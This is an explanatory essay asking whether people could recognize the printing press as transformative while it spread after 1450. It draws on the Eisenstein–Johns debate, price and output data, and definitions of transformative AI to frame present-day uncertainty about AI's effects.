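# Can Contemporaries Recognize a Transformative Technology While It Is Happening?

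## What recognition means, and how printing spread after 1450

A transformative technology is one that changes society as a whole, not only the trade that first uses it. Examples include the printing press, the steam engine and electricity. Their importance is easy to see in hindsight, but it is harder to establish whether people who lived through their arrival could tell, early enough to act, that the change was large.

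Today the question matters in practice mostly because of artificial intelligence. Governments have to decide whether to regulate AI, prepare for its effects on work or leave it alone, without yet knowing how it will turn out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Anyone judging a new invention can likewise miss a large change or fall for a false alarm, a technology that contemporaries judge transformative but that does not prove so.

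Printing in Europe after 1450 makes a good test case. Much of what people wrote about the press survives, so we can compare what they expected with more than five centuries of consequences. But historians still dispute how fast printing changed Europe, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for missing a change that had not yet begun.

### How large a change counts

People use the word "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) argue that all such changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, however much motivation, knowledge and resources it had. Eliminating electricity now, for instance, would disrupt health care and trade and very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. They also grade a change by its breadth, or how many parts of life it affects,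 and its extremity, or how large it is for its time.

On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, a narrowly transformative technology permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. A transformative technology changes most of the important parts of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a key sign is a rise in productivity across the economy. A radically transformative technology shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The two researchers found no consensus that any invention had ever done that alone.

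Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, classify the printing press as a general purpose technology, a category that also includes electricity. Economists use the term for an invention that begins crude, keeps improving and ends up with applications across much of the economy. Printing was probably not as transformative as the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Printing also falls short by these measures. A change as large as the industrial revolution should be easier to recognize than printing was, though perhaps only once it is well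 under way.

Karnofsky (2016) gave the standard definition of transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy: AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition remains in use, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes it beside a stricter one, under which machines would perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered Karnofsky's wording took it to mean something much smaller, on the order of the "4th industrial revolution" discussed in business. The term is also used in different senses. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for a change the size of electricity and "radically transformative" for a change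 of the size Karnofsky meant.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its consequences, which makes the definition hard to apply in advance. He added a more detailed version based partly on ability. AI would count, for example, if it could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. An observer could check that before the economy had changed much. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, uses an economic measure instead. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that it defines transformative AI by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, which would have to grow at three to five times its historical rate or more. A numerical threshold is easier to agree on, but this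 one can be measured only once the economic effects are under way.

There is also no single date when a technology becomes transformative. Bekar and colleagues point out that the electronic computer was clearly not a general purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but people can argue about any date in between. A technology's potential may be visible long before it is realized, and it may never be realized. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, have many features of a general purpose technology, but engineers had not made them efficient enough to spread. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a sudden advance could also have radical effects without a milder stage beforehand to give warning, though they regard the question as underexplored.

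### Four levels of recognition

A technology's direct effects are changes to the product it makes, and its indirect effects come from people using that product. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein relies on this distinction in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*. She separates printing's effects on how books were made, which scholars can describe and roughly count, from the effects of more plentiful books on learning and thought, which scholars have to infer. For example, nearly thirty Italian cities had commissioned printed editions of their statutes by 1500, according to Kohl in *The World of Early Printing and Vassar College*. The direct effect was that several magistrates in a city could each own a copy of the same text. The indirect effect, which Kohl places in the sixteenth century, was a form of government in which trained officials worked from printed rules.

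A technology's indirect effects can easily be larger than its direct ones. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), the greatest economic impact of general purpose technologies often comes from the further inventions they make possible. Someone who sees only the direct effects may therefore miss most of the change.

Recognition can mean at least four things. People may notice that an invention works (level 1), see its direct effects (level 2), foresee its indirect effects (level 3), or judge its overall scale in time to act (level 4). Whether contemporaries recognized printing depends on the level.

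People could see almost at once that the invention worked. In October 1454 the diplomat Aeneas Sylvius Piccolomini, a future pope, was in Frankfurt and saw unbound sections of the Bible that Gutenberg was printing in Mainz. In a letter of March 1455, which Kohl quotes, he praised the clean and correct lettering, passed on reports that the run was 158 or 180 copies, and warned that buyers had already reserved them all.

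Contemporaries took a little over a decade longer to recognize the direct effects. In a book dedication of 1468, the churchman Giovanni Andrea Bussi told Pope Paul II that God had given Christendom a gift that let even paupers acquire books, and that prices had fallen by eighty percent. Writers often used dedications to flatter, and the figure needs checking, but Bussi had seen that printing made books cheaper.

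The record is patchier at level 3. In the 1490s Johannes Trithemius, abbot of Sponheim, wrote a treatise in praise of scribes, which Eisenstein notes he promptly had printed. It argued that monks should go on copying by hand despite the press. He thought copying kept monks from idleness and taught them diligence, devotion and knowledge of Scripture. He also expected parchment to last a thousand years and printed paper to last less. Trithemius had considered how printing might affect monastic life, which is an indirect effect, though a very small part of what followed.

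In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had "changed the appearance and state of the whole world". This is the best-known judgement of the overall scale of the change, and Bacon was right, but he wrote too late for it to count as level 4. The change had begun some 170 years earlier, and Europe had long since settled how it would adopt the press.

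All four were educated men who lived among books. Their remarks show that some people had noticed by a certain date, but not that most people had.

### From hand copying to the press

Before 1450 Europeans copied books by hand. Monks did much of this work in monastery writing rooms (scriptoria) until lay stationers began to take it over in the twelfth century. To supply the universities, a stationer divided a text among several copyists and paid each by the piece, an arrangement known as the pecia system. A commercial book trade therefore existed well before printing, but copying was slow. One man took about a year to copy a Bible, according to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024). The trade also left almost no statistics, and Eisenstein points out that there are no figures at all for output in the last fifty years before print.

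Printing existed before Johannes Gutenberg. European craftsmen already made pictures and short texts from carved woodblocks, and Boston University notes that movable characters existed in China by around 1000 CE. But a woodblock wore out and could print only one text. Gutenberg instead cast each letter as a separate piece of metal, which a printer could set into a page, take out and use again.

According to Kohl, an engraver cut a letter, raised and in reverse, on the end of a steel punch, much as coin makers did. He hammered the punch into a block of copper, which left a hollow image of the letter called a matrix. The matrix went into the bottom of a hand-held mould, and a workman ladled in a molten alloy of lead, antimony and tin, which hardened almost immediately into a piece of type. He could cast the same letter as often as he liked. Compositors then set the type into pages, and printers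 inked it and pressed dampened paper against it. The ink had to cling to metal, and advances in oil painting had made it sticky enough. Paper had already largely replaced animal skin. Most of the components had been available to craftsmen for decades, and a visitor to the workshop would have found few things in it strange on their own.

Gutenberg took more than ten years to put them together. Witnesses in a lawsuit at Strasbourg in 1439 mentioned a press, and a goldsmith testified that he had earned about a hundred gulden from Gutenberg for work connected with printing. By 1448 Gutenberg was back in his native Mainz and borrowing money. From 1449 a partner, Johann Fust, advanced him roughly 1,600 gulden, at a time when a stone mansion in the city sold for 100. Much of the money went into a Latin Bible of 1,286 pages. Cutting the punches for some 290 different characters may have taken 200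 working days. The run of about 180 copies was nearly finished in March 1455. That November the partners' quarrel over the money ended in court, and Fust seems to have kept much of the equipment.

At this stage the gain over hand copying was considerable but not enormous. In one reconstruction that Kohl cites, twelve to twenty workmen took thirty months to produce 180 Bibles, which amounts to thirty to fifty years of labour. That is three and a half to six Bibles per worker per year, compared with one for a scribe. The figures are rough, and they count all the work of developing the type against a single book, although later books could reuse the tools.

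### The spread to 1500

Few people knew how to cast type, and they carried the knowledge out of Mainz in person. The printers Sweynheym and Pannartz set up Italy's first press at Subiaco in the 1460s. Nicolas Jenson, who had learned the craft in Mainz, opened a shop in Venice in 1470. By the end of the century, 216 printers or publishers had issued books in Venice, almost four times as many as in Milan. The business was risky, and many firms closed after a book or two.

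In VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar counts 205 cities that acquired a press between 1450 and 1500. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get one, other things equal, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had none. In 1500, how much of the new technology people could see depended a good deal on where they lived.

Incunabula are works printed in Europe with movable type before 1501. The British Library's *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue*, which covers nearly all known examples, listed 30,596 editions in October 2024, including a few misdated items from the sixteenth century. Eisenstein estimated that an average edition ran to between two hundred and one thousand copies. A count on Wikipedia, based on the same catalogue, gives 282 printing towns and cities, more than Dittmar's figure, probably because it includes smaller places.

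The number of cities with a press is a leading signal, meaning that it changes before a technology's wider effects arrive. A well-travelled observer could in principle have followed it from decade to decade. City growth is a lagging signal, which changes only afterwards. Dittmar (2011), in the journal article *Information technology and economic change*, found that cities with a press in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities, but an observer in 1500 could not have seen that growth. However, leading signals can rise just as quickly for a technology that turns out to have little effect, because investors and craftsmen sometimes rush into it.

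Economists who study AI face the same difficulty. Syverson (2026) observes that by 2025, investment in AI infrastructure, a leading signal, had become impossible to miss in aggregate statistics. Productivity growth, a lagging signal, had also picked up, but the acceleration began when AI investment was still small and coincided with a burst of job changes and new businesses as the pandemic eased. It may therefore have other causes. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible explanation the longer the acceleration lasts.

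## How historians disagree about the speed of the change

Historians agree that printing had reached most regions of Europe by 1500, but they disagree about how much effect it had had by then, and so about how much there was for contemporaries to notice.

Eisenstein (1968), in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, argued that the change was fast, and called it an "invisible revolution" of the late fifteenth century. Thirty years later Adrian Johns, a historian of science, argued in *The Nature of the Book* that people had to make printed books reliable, which took centuries. Most later scholars respond to one or the other.

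### Eisenstein's abrupt change

Eisenstein dated the change from the spread of presses to major cities, roughly from the 1450s to 1500, rather than from Gutenberg's workshop, because it is hard to establish what happened there. Before the mid-fifteenth century, Europe had no print shops and none of the trades and sales networks that grew up around them. By the early sixteenth century, every regional centre had them. She expanded the argument to two volumes in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Duffy (2000), who reviewed the work in *The Unacknowledged Revolution* for a series on the twentieth century's most important books in intellectual history, puts particular weight on the years from 1460 to 1480, when presses went from rare to common.

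The case for an abrupt change rests first on output. Eisenstein estimated that a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little less than a year, whereas printers issued editions of hundreds of copies. She used the poor scholar in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, who longed for twenty books, as an example. By her reckoning, it took ten copyists to serve one such scholar until the 1450s, but before 1500 one printer was serving twenty scholars, which would have taken two hundred copyists.

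She based the printer's half of the comparison on a count of 268 printers in Venice who produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, or about 370 a year each. She said that she had simplified the figures, and they overstate the press's advantage because each "printer" in the count is a whole shop. If a Venetian shop employed twelve to twenty workmen, as one reconstruction suggests Gutenberg's did, each workman produced perhaps nine to fifteen times as many books as a copyist. That is far less than two hundred times as many, but still a very large gain for one trade within a working lifetime.

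Printers could soon make more books than they could sell. The firm of Zainer in Augsburg printed 36,000 books, twice the city's population at the time. Copyists had struggled to meet existing demand, so a glut of books was new, and booksellers could hardly have missed it. The cost per book also fell sharply. According to an October 1979 review of Eisenstein's book in The New York Review of Books, a press printed 1,025 copies of Plato's works in Latin in 1484 for about three times the cost of a single manuscript.

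Eisenstein traced the wider effects mainly to dissemination, standardization and what she called fixity. On dissemination, she was more interested in how cheaper books brought different texts together on one reader's shelf than in how widely copies spread. A scholar could now compare authors and see where they disagreed without travelling between libraries. For instance, printers issued both Ptolemy's ancient maps and medieval maps of the world, and the resulting confusion encouraged people to sort it out.

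Early printers issued mostly old texts, and Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, two French historians of the book, had concluded that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories. Eisenstein replied that having many old texts at hand may have helped people form those theories. She also thought that printing spread magic and mysticism as well as enlightenment. A collection of writings credited to an Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus, went through fifteen editions before 1500, and scholars did not show until much later that it was compiled in the third century CE.

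Standardization let readers in different places look at the same page, map or table. Early printed books were full of mistakes, but Eisenstein saw even the printed list of errata as a sign of the change. Erasmus could tell scattered readers at the same time exactly which words were wrong, which Saint Jerome could not do in the age of scribes.

Fixity is the power of print to preserve a text in many identical copies. Scribes introduced new mistakes each time they copied a book, so errors accumulated as copies multiplied. The University of Oregon's *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* explains that with print, more copies made the accurate text easier to identify. Williams (2004), in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, calls fixity crucial to Eisenstein's claim that printing helped modern science to emerge. Scientists could build on earlier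 observations only if the records survived intact.

One of Eisenstein's two explanations for why so large a change could go unnoticed was that early printed books looked like manuscripts, even though the method of production had changed completely. Printers imitated scribes, and scribes imitated printers so thoroughly that most late fifteenth-century manuscripts are copies of printed books. Whiki's *Eisenstein 1983*, a set of reading notes on the abridged edition of her book, quotes her description of handwork and presswork as "almost indistinguishable" in appearance.

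Eisenstein's other explanation was that historians depend on print at every stage of their work, from card files to page proofs, and can study the earlier age only "through a veil of print". A modern critical edition, for example, collates manuscripts that a medieval scholar with a single copy could never have compared. Contemporaries did not have this problem, since anyone over forty in 1490 could remember a time when printed books were rare or unknown. But they had no way to tell which features of the old world were about to disappear.

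If Eisenstein is right, someone in 1480 would have noticed little change from finished books alone but could have seen much more of it in a print shop. She thought printers felt the effects first, because they were the first to read what they printed. By 1520 the spread of printing was plain to anyone who travelled, and Martin Luther had shown how widely one author's work could sell. The historian A. G. Dickens, quoted by the University of Oregon, estimated that Luther's thirty publications between 1517 and 1520 probably sold well over 300,000 copies. By 1600 scholars should have been able to see effects on knowledge itself. In a passage reproduced by A Working Library, Eisenstein held that methods of mapping the earth, charting the planets and codifying laws had all been revolutionized before the century ended.

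Her critics doubted both her evidence and how fast she said change came. The historian Anthony Grafton, quoted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, complained that she pulled facts "out of shape" and relied on other historians' books instead of archives. He also thought she understated how far a text could circulate in stable form before printing. This last objection weakens her argument most, because printing changed less if manuscripts were already stable. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books admired the book but expected such an invention to take a few generations to have its full effect.

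The size of the jump in output is also uncertain. The University of Oregon estimates that more than nine million books were printed between 1453 and 1503, probably more than Europe's scribes had copied since the fall of Rome. Nobody in 1503 could have calculated either total, and even now the comparison is little better than a guess because no figures exist for the scribes' last fifty years.

### Johns's slower change

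Johns accepted that printing mattered but denied that the press itself made books reliable. *Printing practice done by the book*, in Times Higher Education, summarizes his argument that treating fixity as an innate quality of print, and then using it to explain the Reformation or the scientific revolution, confuses cause and effect. People came to trust printed books because printers, authors, guilds and governments spent centuries making them trustworthy.

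Johns, in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, gives several examples of how untrustworthy early printed books were. Early printers saw themselves as craftsmen and felt free to interpret an author's words, so an author who wanted control had to supervise the work in person. Pirates began printing soon after the invention of the press, and by around 1525 they were producing unauthorized versions of Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his own printers.

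Johns and Eisenstein sometimes draw opposite lessons from the same case. In 1631 the English king's official Bible printer left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery and was fined. Johns includes this notorious misprint in his history of unreliable printing. Eisenstein saw it as evidence of print's power to standardize texts, because no group of scribes could have made the same mistake in every copy.

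They also disagree about Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer, whom Eisenstein had used to illustrate fixity. Tycho printed his observations on a press at his own castle and, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*, delivered copies by hand to educated noblemen and universities. Williams reports that Johns takes the case to show that print preserved a text only when people used it in particular ways. Johns's reading is more convincing, because if an astronomer needed a private press and personal delivery to publish a book that readers could trust, the ordinary book trade evidently could not be relied on to produce one.

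Johns's account of how print became reliable centres on England in the later seventeenth century, two hundred years after Gutenberg. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of notes on his book, describes the methods of the Royal Society, the scientific academy in London. Fellows could enter a discovery in a register, which recorded who had made it and when. The society borrowed this practice from the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade. Chosen fellows also read new books and reported on them to a meeting, so that others could rely on their judgement. Henry Oldenburg published a journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. Despite these measures, people routinely stole the chemist Robert Boyle's notes.

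Reviewers disagree about how strong a claim Johns is making. Worden, in *Pens and Heads*, takes him to believe that until at least the nineteenth century printed books presented readers with as many problems as manuscripts had. Kirkus Reviews finds a more moderate claim, that print brought a degree of fixity but that piracy and other circumstances undermined it. The moderate version is easier to defend. Piracy made it hard to know whether a text was what the author had written, but a pirated edition still consisted of hundreds of copies that closely resembled one another, so its readers could compare notes. Worden also thinks that Eisenstein argued for certainty and standardization less insistently than Johns suggests, and she did describe printing as "an agent, not the agent" of change.

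Johns also argues that later writers constructed the idea of a printing revolution. No printed book bore Gutenberg's name, and rival stories arose about who had invented printing. A patriotic Dutch history of 1588 credited Laurens Coster of Haarlem, and Fust had supposedly stolen the secret from him. In seventeenth-century England, the origin of printing became a political question. William Prynne held that William Caxton, England's first printer, had brought the craft to the country, which meant that the king had no special claim to it. Richard Atkyns, a royalist, answered with a story that the king had paid to lure a workman from Haarlem to Oxford, so printing belonged to the crown. The owner of Coster's old house removed the inscription from it because so many English travellers came to Haarlem to look for evidence.

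In Johns's view, people were settling what printing was, and who should control it, as they argued about where it came from. This explains much about the legends and who stood to gain from them, but not the belief that printing had changed the world, because Bacon had published that judgement in 1620, decades before the English quarrel.

On Johns's account, someone in 1480 could have seen a new way of making books, but readers still had to judge each book on its merits, much as they judged manuscripts. By 1520 the same person could have seen far more print and good reasons to distrust it. Even in 1600, the most important developments were still to come. On this account, print had not yet made knowledge more certain, so a scholar who wrote that year that it had would have been making a prediction, and contemporaries who did not mention such a change may not have overlooked anything.

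### The exchange of 2002

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* published a debate between Eisenstein and Johns. Rettberg's *articles i want to read soon about the transition to print* lists its four parts: an introduction by Grafton, an essay by Eisenstein, a response by Johns and a short reply from Eisenstein. Grafton had criticized Eisenstein severely two decades earlier, but he now wrote that nobody had done more to shape the history of the book as a field. Williams, who summarizes much of the exchange, reports that Grafton valued it as a chance to watch historians of different generations at work.

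Eisenstein (2002) opened the argument in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*. According to Williams, she called Johns's book impressive in many respects and thought the two of them agreed more than reviewers had supposed. Historians had by then stopped ignoring the printing revolution, but she complained that some of them, Johns in particular, had begun to treat the move from script to print as inconsequential.

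Her main objection was that Johns skipped over hundreds of years and treated the arrival of print shops in the fifteenth century and the industrialization of printing four hundred years later as one change. This is a fair criticism of his method, because almost any change will look slow if a historian counts the next one as part of it.

In *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, Johns (2002) replied that he had meant to supplement Eisenstein's book, not replace it, and agreed that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history. But he thought her approach had trouble accommodating newer research, such as studies of how people read, and that its shortcomings could not easily be fixed from within. In a line quoted by Werlin (2014) in *The News Is Born*, Johns wrote that Eisenstein asks what print culture is, while he asks how printing's historic role "came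 to be shaped".

Eisenstein held to her position in a three-page reply that closed the exchange. In 2005 she added an essay on the controversies to the second edition of her abridged book and reaffirmed that printing had brought about a communications revolution.

By the end of their debate, Eisenstein and Johns agreed that printing had been important, but they still disagreed about whether its effects came from the press or from what people decided to do with it. If Eisenstein is right that they came from the press, a very clever observer in 1480 could in principle have predicted them from the machine itself. A press makes many copies of the same text, so scholars far apart can compare what they read and correct it. If Johns is right, the observer would also have had to foresee guild rules, copyright and scientific societies, which no one could have inferred from the workshop.

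### The survival of handwriting

For several decades after Gutenberg, scribes and printers worked side by side and copied each other's products. McKitterick's *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order, 1450–1830* describes their relationship in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries as frequently "less a revolution than an accommodation". McKitterick, a former librarian of Trinity College, Cambridge, stresses how much copies of a single edition could differ, because the printed sheets varied and binders combined them unpredictably. He says printers had always known this, but modern scholars had to rediscover it.

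McKitterick also thinks contemporaries could see that innovation in printing was gradual, perhaps especially the generations born after about 1470. They had grown up with the press and watched printers improve type, illustrations and the press itself a little at a time. As evidence he cites a decree from the Fifth Lateran Council, a Church assembly of the 1510s, which described printing as "invented, or rather improved and perfected". But according to the decree, this had happened particularly in "our time", which fits a sense of rapid recent change about as well.

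He divides attitudes to print into four periods. Until the early sixteenth century, people marvelled at its speed and at the many copies of what seemed to be the same text. From the mid-sixteenth century through the seventeenth, they worried about errors and about a growth in the number of books that nobody seemed able to stop. Eighteenth-century antiquarians took up the history of printing, and in the early nineteenth century, as the trade industrialized, interest returned to its speed and social effects. If he is right, an observer in 1480 would have admired the invention, one in 1520 would have been getting used to it, and one in 1600 would have been complaining that there was too much to read. People who complained had also recognized the change, though only after the number of books had grown.

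In a review, Johns (2006) welcomed McKitterick's evidence that printed books became uniform through people's efforts, not simply because of the press. He also endorsed the idea of a history of how people understood print. But he found that McKitterick's analysis stopped whenever it approached politics, religion or science, and he wrote that the revisionists still had no synthesis to rival Eisenstein's. This gap was serious because the revisionists had shown only that early printed books were less uniform than Eisenstein supposed. They needed a further argument to show that this delayed print's effects on religion or science, and McKitterick did not supply one.

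The historian Andrew Pettegree, whose book *The Invention of News* covers 1400 to 1800, has looked at where print did and did not displace handwriting. Werlin's review of the book starts with Venice in the 1650s. The city had been a capital of printing since the fifteenth century, and people in Amsterdam, Hamburg and London had been buying printed news for decades, but Venetians still got theirs from expensive handwritten newsletters called *avvisi*. Scribes were cheap to hire, and a writer could tell different customers different things, which mattered in a city where information was valuable and could be dangerous. Pettegree thinks Venetians kept using the newsletters because the service still worked.

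Yet Pettegree also calls the Reformation Europe's "first mass-media news event". Print transformed religious argument in Germany within a few years, but took much longer to transform the news. Even where printed news caught on, most ventures failed. Of more than 300 periodicals founded in England between 1641 and 1655, 84 percent produced only a few issues.

If Pettegree is right, what people could see depended on the date and on which use of print they were watching. In 1480 they would have found both scribes and printers in business. In 1520 a German following the quarrel over Luther could have seen print at its most powerful, but a Venetian reading the news in 1600 would have seen mostly handwriting. Judging the press by whether the old method was dying out would therefore have been a mistake, because a Venetian could have dismissed it on those grounds two hundred years after Gutenberg.

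### Indulgences and blank forms

The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass accepts that Eisenstein's thesis has problems but thinks the revolution was even larger than she proposed. In his view, historians who stress the survival of manuscripts have confused printing with the printing of books. When Britain took its first census of production, in 1907, books made up only 14 percent of the value of everything printed. Most of the rest was job printing, the trade's term for forms, notices, tickets and other short items.

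We can infer little about the 1400s from a 1907 figure, but early printers did take on very large orders for such work. Many were for indulgences, documents in which the Church granted remission of sins, usually in return for money. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible in 1454–55 to print 2,000 of them. In Augsburg in 1480, one printer produced 20,000 certificates of confession, four to a sheet, and another produced 12,000 indulgences. In 1499–1500, Johann Luschner printed 142,950 indulgences for the monastery of Montserrat in Spain. The largest ordinary book edition at the time was about a thousand copies.

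Print runs make indulgences look like more work than they were, because an indulgence was usually one side of a single piece of paper. Gutenberg's 180 Bibles, at 1,286 pages each, came to about 231,000 printed pages, considerably more than the whole Montserrat order. Stallybrass grants that indulgences were a small share of all the sheets printed. Indulgences mattered because they reached so many people. They also raised money for wars against the Ottomans, for the papacy, and for local hospitals, roads and harbours. Luther attacked their sale in his Ninety-five Theses of 1517. Governments copied the method, and by 1515 the London printer Richard Pynson was producing blank forms to help collect a tax for Henry VIII.

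These forms had spaces for a name and a date, which a clerk filled in by hand. Stallybrass concludes that printing's most radical effect was to make people write more. If so, print partly caused the survival of handwriting, which McKitterick and Pettegree treat as a sign that print had limits. The argument works well for forms but less well for the Venetian newsletters, which scribes wrote out in full.

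Eisenstein anticipated part of this in 1968. She wrote that the indulgences and calendars printed in Mainz deserved at least as much attention as the Bibles, and that job printing served advertising, propaganda and bureaucracy in ways no scribe could. She thought the mass production of indulgences was a neat example of a change that people overlook. The earliest known piece of printing from England is an indulgence, which Caxton issued in 1476.

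People at the time could easily have overlooked this too. If Stallybrass is right, an Augsburg parishioner in 1480 who would never own a book may well have held a piece of print. By 1520 much of Germany was arguing about the doctrine and money involved in indulgences, but not about how printers made them. By 1600 printed forms had been in use for almost 150 years and were probably too ordinary to remark on. Most people who wrote about printing were scholars, and they wrote about books. Catalogues that count editions have a similar bias, because they give the Montserrat order one entry, just as they would a book printed in two hundred copies.

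### How much there was to recognize

Much of this dispute is about which effect of printing to date. Book production changed within about fifty years, and Eisenstein's critics do not seriously deny it. Johns himself, in an essay quoted in *The Coming of Print, Authority and Subversion, and the Industrial Revolution* (2018), wrote that printing "made possible major changes in the manufacture, character, and commerce of books". Print took much longer to become reliable, and Johns and McKitterick have the stronger evidence on this point. The effect of print on how people thought falls between the two. It is the most important of the three effects. It is also the hardest to settle, because nobody can measure it directly and the best-known cases, such as Tycho's, support more than one reading.

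The economic evidence fits a middle position. Dittmar found that cities with early presses grew faster between 1500 and 1600. This suggests that print had large effects well before books became dependable, but that those effects were not yet visible in 1500.

On all of these accounts, the direct effects were visible by 1480, and a bookseller or scholar in a city with a press should have noticed that books were more plentiful. If Eisenstein is right, the indirect effects had begun by 1500 among people who owned many books, and a perceptive scholar might have felt them. On Johns's view, the changes in science that depended on trustworthy print were then more than a century and a half away, so it makes no sense to blame anyone for failing to see them.

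His view also changes how we should read contemporaries who complained about print. Someone in 1525 who called printed books corrupt and unreliable looks short-sighted if fixity came with the press, but was right if it did not. Eisenstein returned to such reactions in a 2011 book. They are poor evidence that contemporaries failed to recognize the change unless we first decide how reliable printed books were at the time.

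Johns's argument does not excuse every contemporary who missed the change, though. Religious controversy did not need dependable texts, and the pirated editions that made Luther's Bible hard to trust also reached far more readers than his own printers could. By the mid-1520s, on any of these accounts, print had already had a large effect on religion, and a bishop or prince who still thought of the press as only a cheaper way to copy books was wrong.

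## What figures would have shown an observer in 1500

Nobody in 1500 kept statistics on the European economy, so contemporaries could not have measured the effects of printing. Economic historians have since reconstructed some of the figures. With these, we can ask when a hypothetical observer who knew every book price, every city's population and the output of every trade would have noticed a change. If even this observer would have seen little by 1500, we should not infer much from the silence of people who had only their own observations and account books.

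### Prices and presses

Book prices were the first figure to change. Dittmar, relying on work by the economic historians Gregory Clark and Jan Luiten van Zanden, estimates that the inflation-adjusted price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Much of the fall may have come within a few years. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, part of a research project on sudden jumps in technology, Dutch prices fell about fivefold between the 1460s and 1485. The eighty percent fall that Bussi reported to the pope was probably too high for 1468, when printers had only just reached Rome, but Dutch prices had dropped about that much by 1485.

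The figures from before printing are much weaker. Clark found only 32 English book prices from before 1450, for manuscripts that varied widely in size and quality. His series also shows an earlier drop in prices, around 1350, which the economist Timothy Irwin attributes to the arrival of paper-making. AI Impacts concludes that printing broke the trend if the trend is measured from after that drop, but finds no clear break if the drop is included. An observer with the whole English record might reasonably have seen printing as continuing a fall in prices that began with paper.

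Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold later collected new archival evidence on book prices. They report on the LSE's business blog that prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or by 1.7 percent after adjusting for differences in content, format and illustration. At 2.4 percent a year, prices would have fallen by 70 percent in fifty years, close to the older estimates. But the decline they found lasted decades longer than the one in Clark's English series, where prices levelled off around 1530. A long decline suggests that a technology is still improving, rather than that it brought a one-off saving. English prices were still falling in 1500 on either account, so the observer could not have told which kind of change printing had brought.

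Some of the fall in prices came from competition rather than directly from the press. Dittmar and Seabold estimate that each additional printing firm in a city lowered book prices there by 25 percent. Printers also made different books. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), the economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues that printing encouraged shorter and simpler books for poorer and less literate readers. If so, an average price misses part of the change, because a cheap pamphlet bought by someone who had never owned a book is a new product rather than a cheaper version of a manuscript.

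The spread of presses was the other early signal. The 205 cities that had a press by 1500 were only 11 percent of the historic cities in the countries Dittmar covers, but printers went to large places. Among cities whose populations historians know, those with presses held 58 percent of the people. Coverage was very uneven, with presses in 56 cities in Italy and three in England.

For a printer who could not make his own type, a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and the return was uncertain. The number of presses therefore measured investment in printing, not its effects. Many early printers wandered from town to town looking for a backer, and historians describe where they settled as partly luck.

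Rising pay for professors was also an early sign of printing's indirect effects. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about the same as a skilled worker. Dittmar and Seabold find that professors' salaries rose sharply after presses reached Italian cities in the late 1460s and 1470s. The largest increases went to teachers of scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, and universities began to offer more courses in them. They argue that printing enlarged the market for ideas and changed how scholars made their reputations, so universities had to pay more for talent. University paymasters would have had the salaries in their own records, but they would have had little reason to connect the increases with printing, and a rise in one small profession's pay could have had many other causes.

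### Why the economy as a whole barely moved

Suppose the observer also had complete national accounts. Economists use growth accounting to split an economy's growth into the contributions of its sectors and inputs. For productivity, the rule is roughly:

contribution to the economy's growth = the sector's share of the economy × the sector's productivity growth

A small sector therefore contributes little even if it improves enormously. Clark measured the productivity of English book-making by comparing a building craftsman's wage with the price of a standard book, and found a twentyfold gain in the first two hundred years of printing, or about 1.5 percent a year. Nobody knows what share of the economy was spent on books, but if it was 0.1 percent, printing added 0.1 percent of 1.5 percent, or about 0.0015 percent a year, to the growth of the whole economy. After two centuries, the economy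 would have been 0.3 percent more productive than without the press.

By 1500 the effect would have been smaller still. If a two-thirds fall in prices meant that productivity had tripled, the same assumed share gives a total gain of about 0.1 percent over fifty years, which one bad harvest would hide. Even if books had made up one percent of the economy, the gain over two centuries would have been only 3 percent. For printing to add 0.1 percent a year, books would have had to make up nearly 7 percent of the economy.

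Dittmar reports that Clark, in a 2001 paper, called printing's effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small" for this reason. Clark also relied on the fact that demand for books did not respond very strongly to price. When the price of books falls by two-thirds, total spending on them rises only if people buy more than three times as many. If they buy fewer, the sector shrinks as a share of the economy while it becomes more productive, and its contribution to growth shrinks too.

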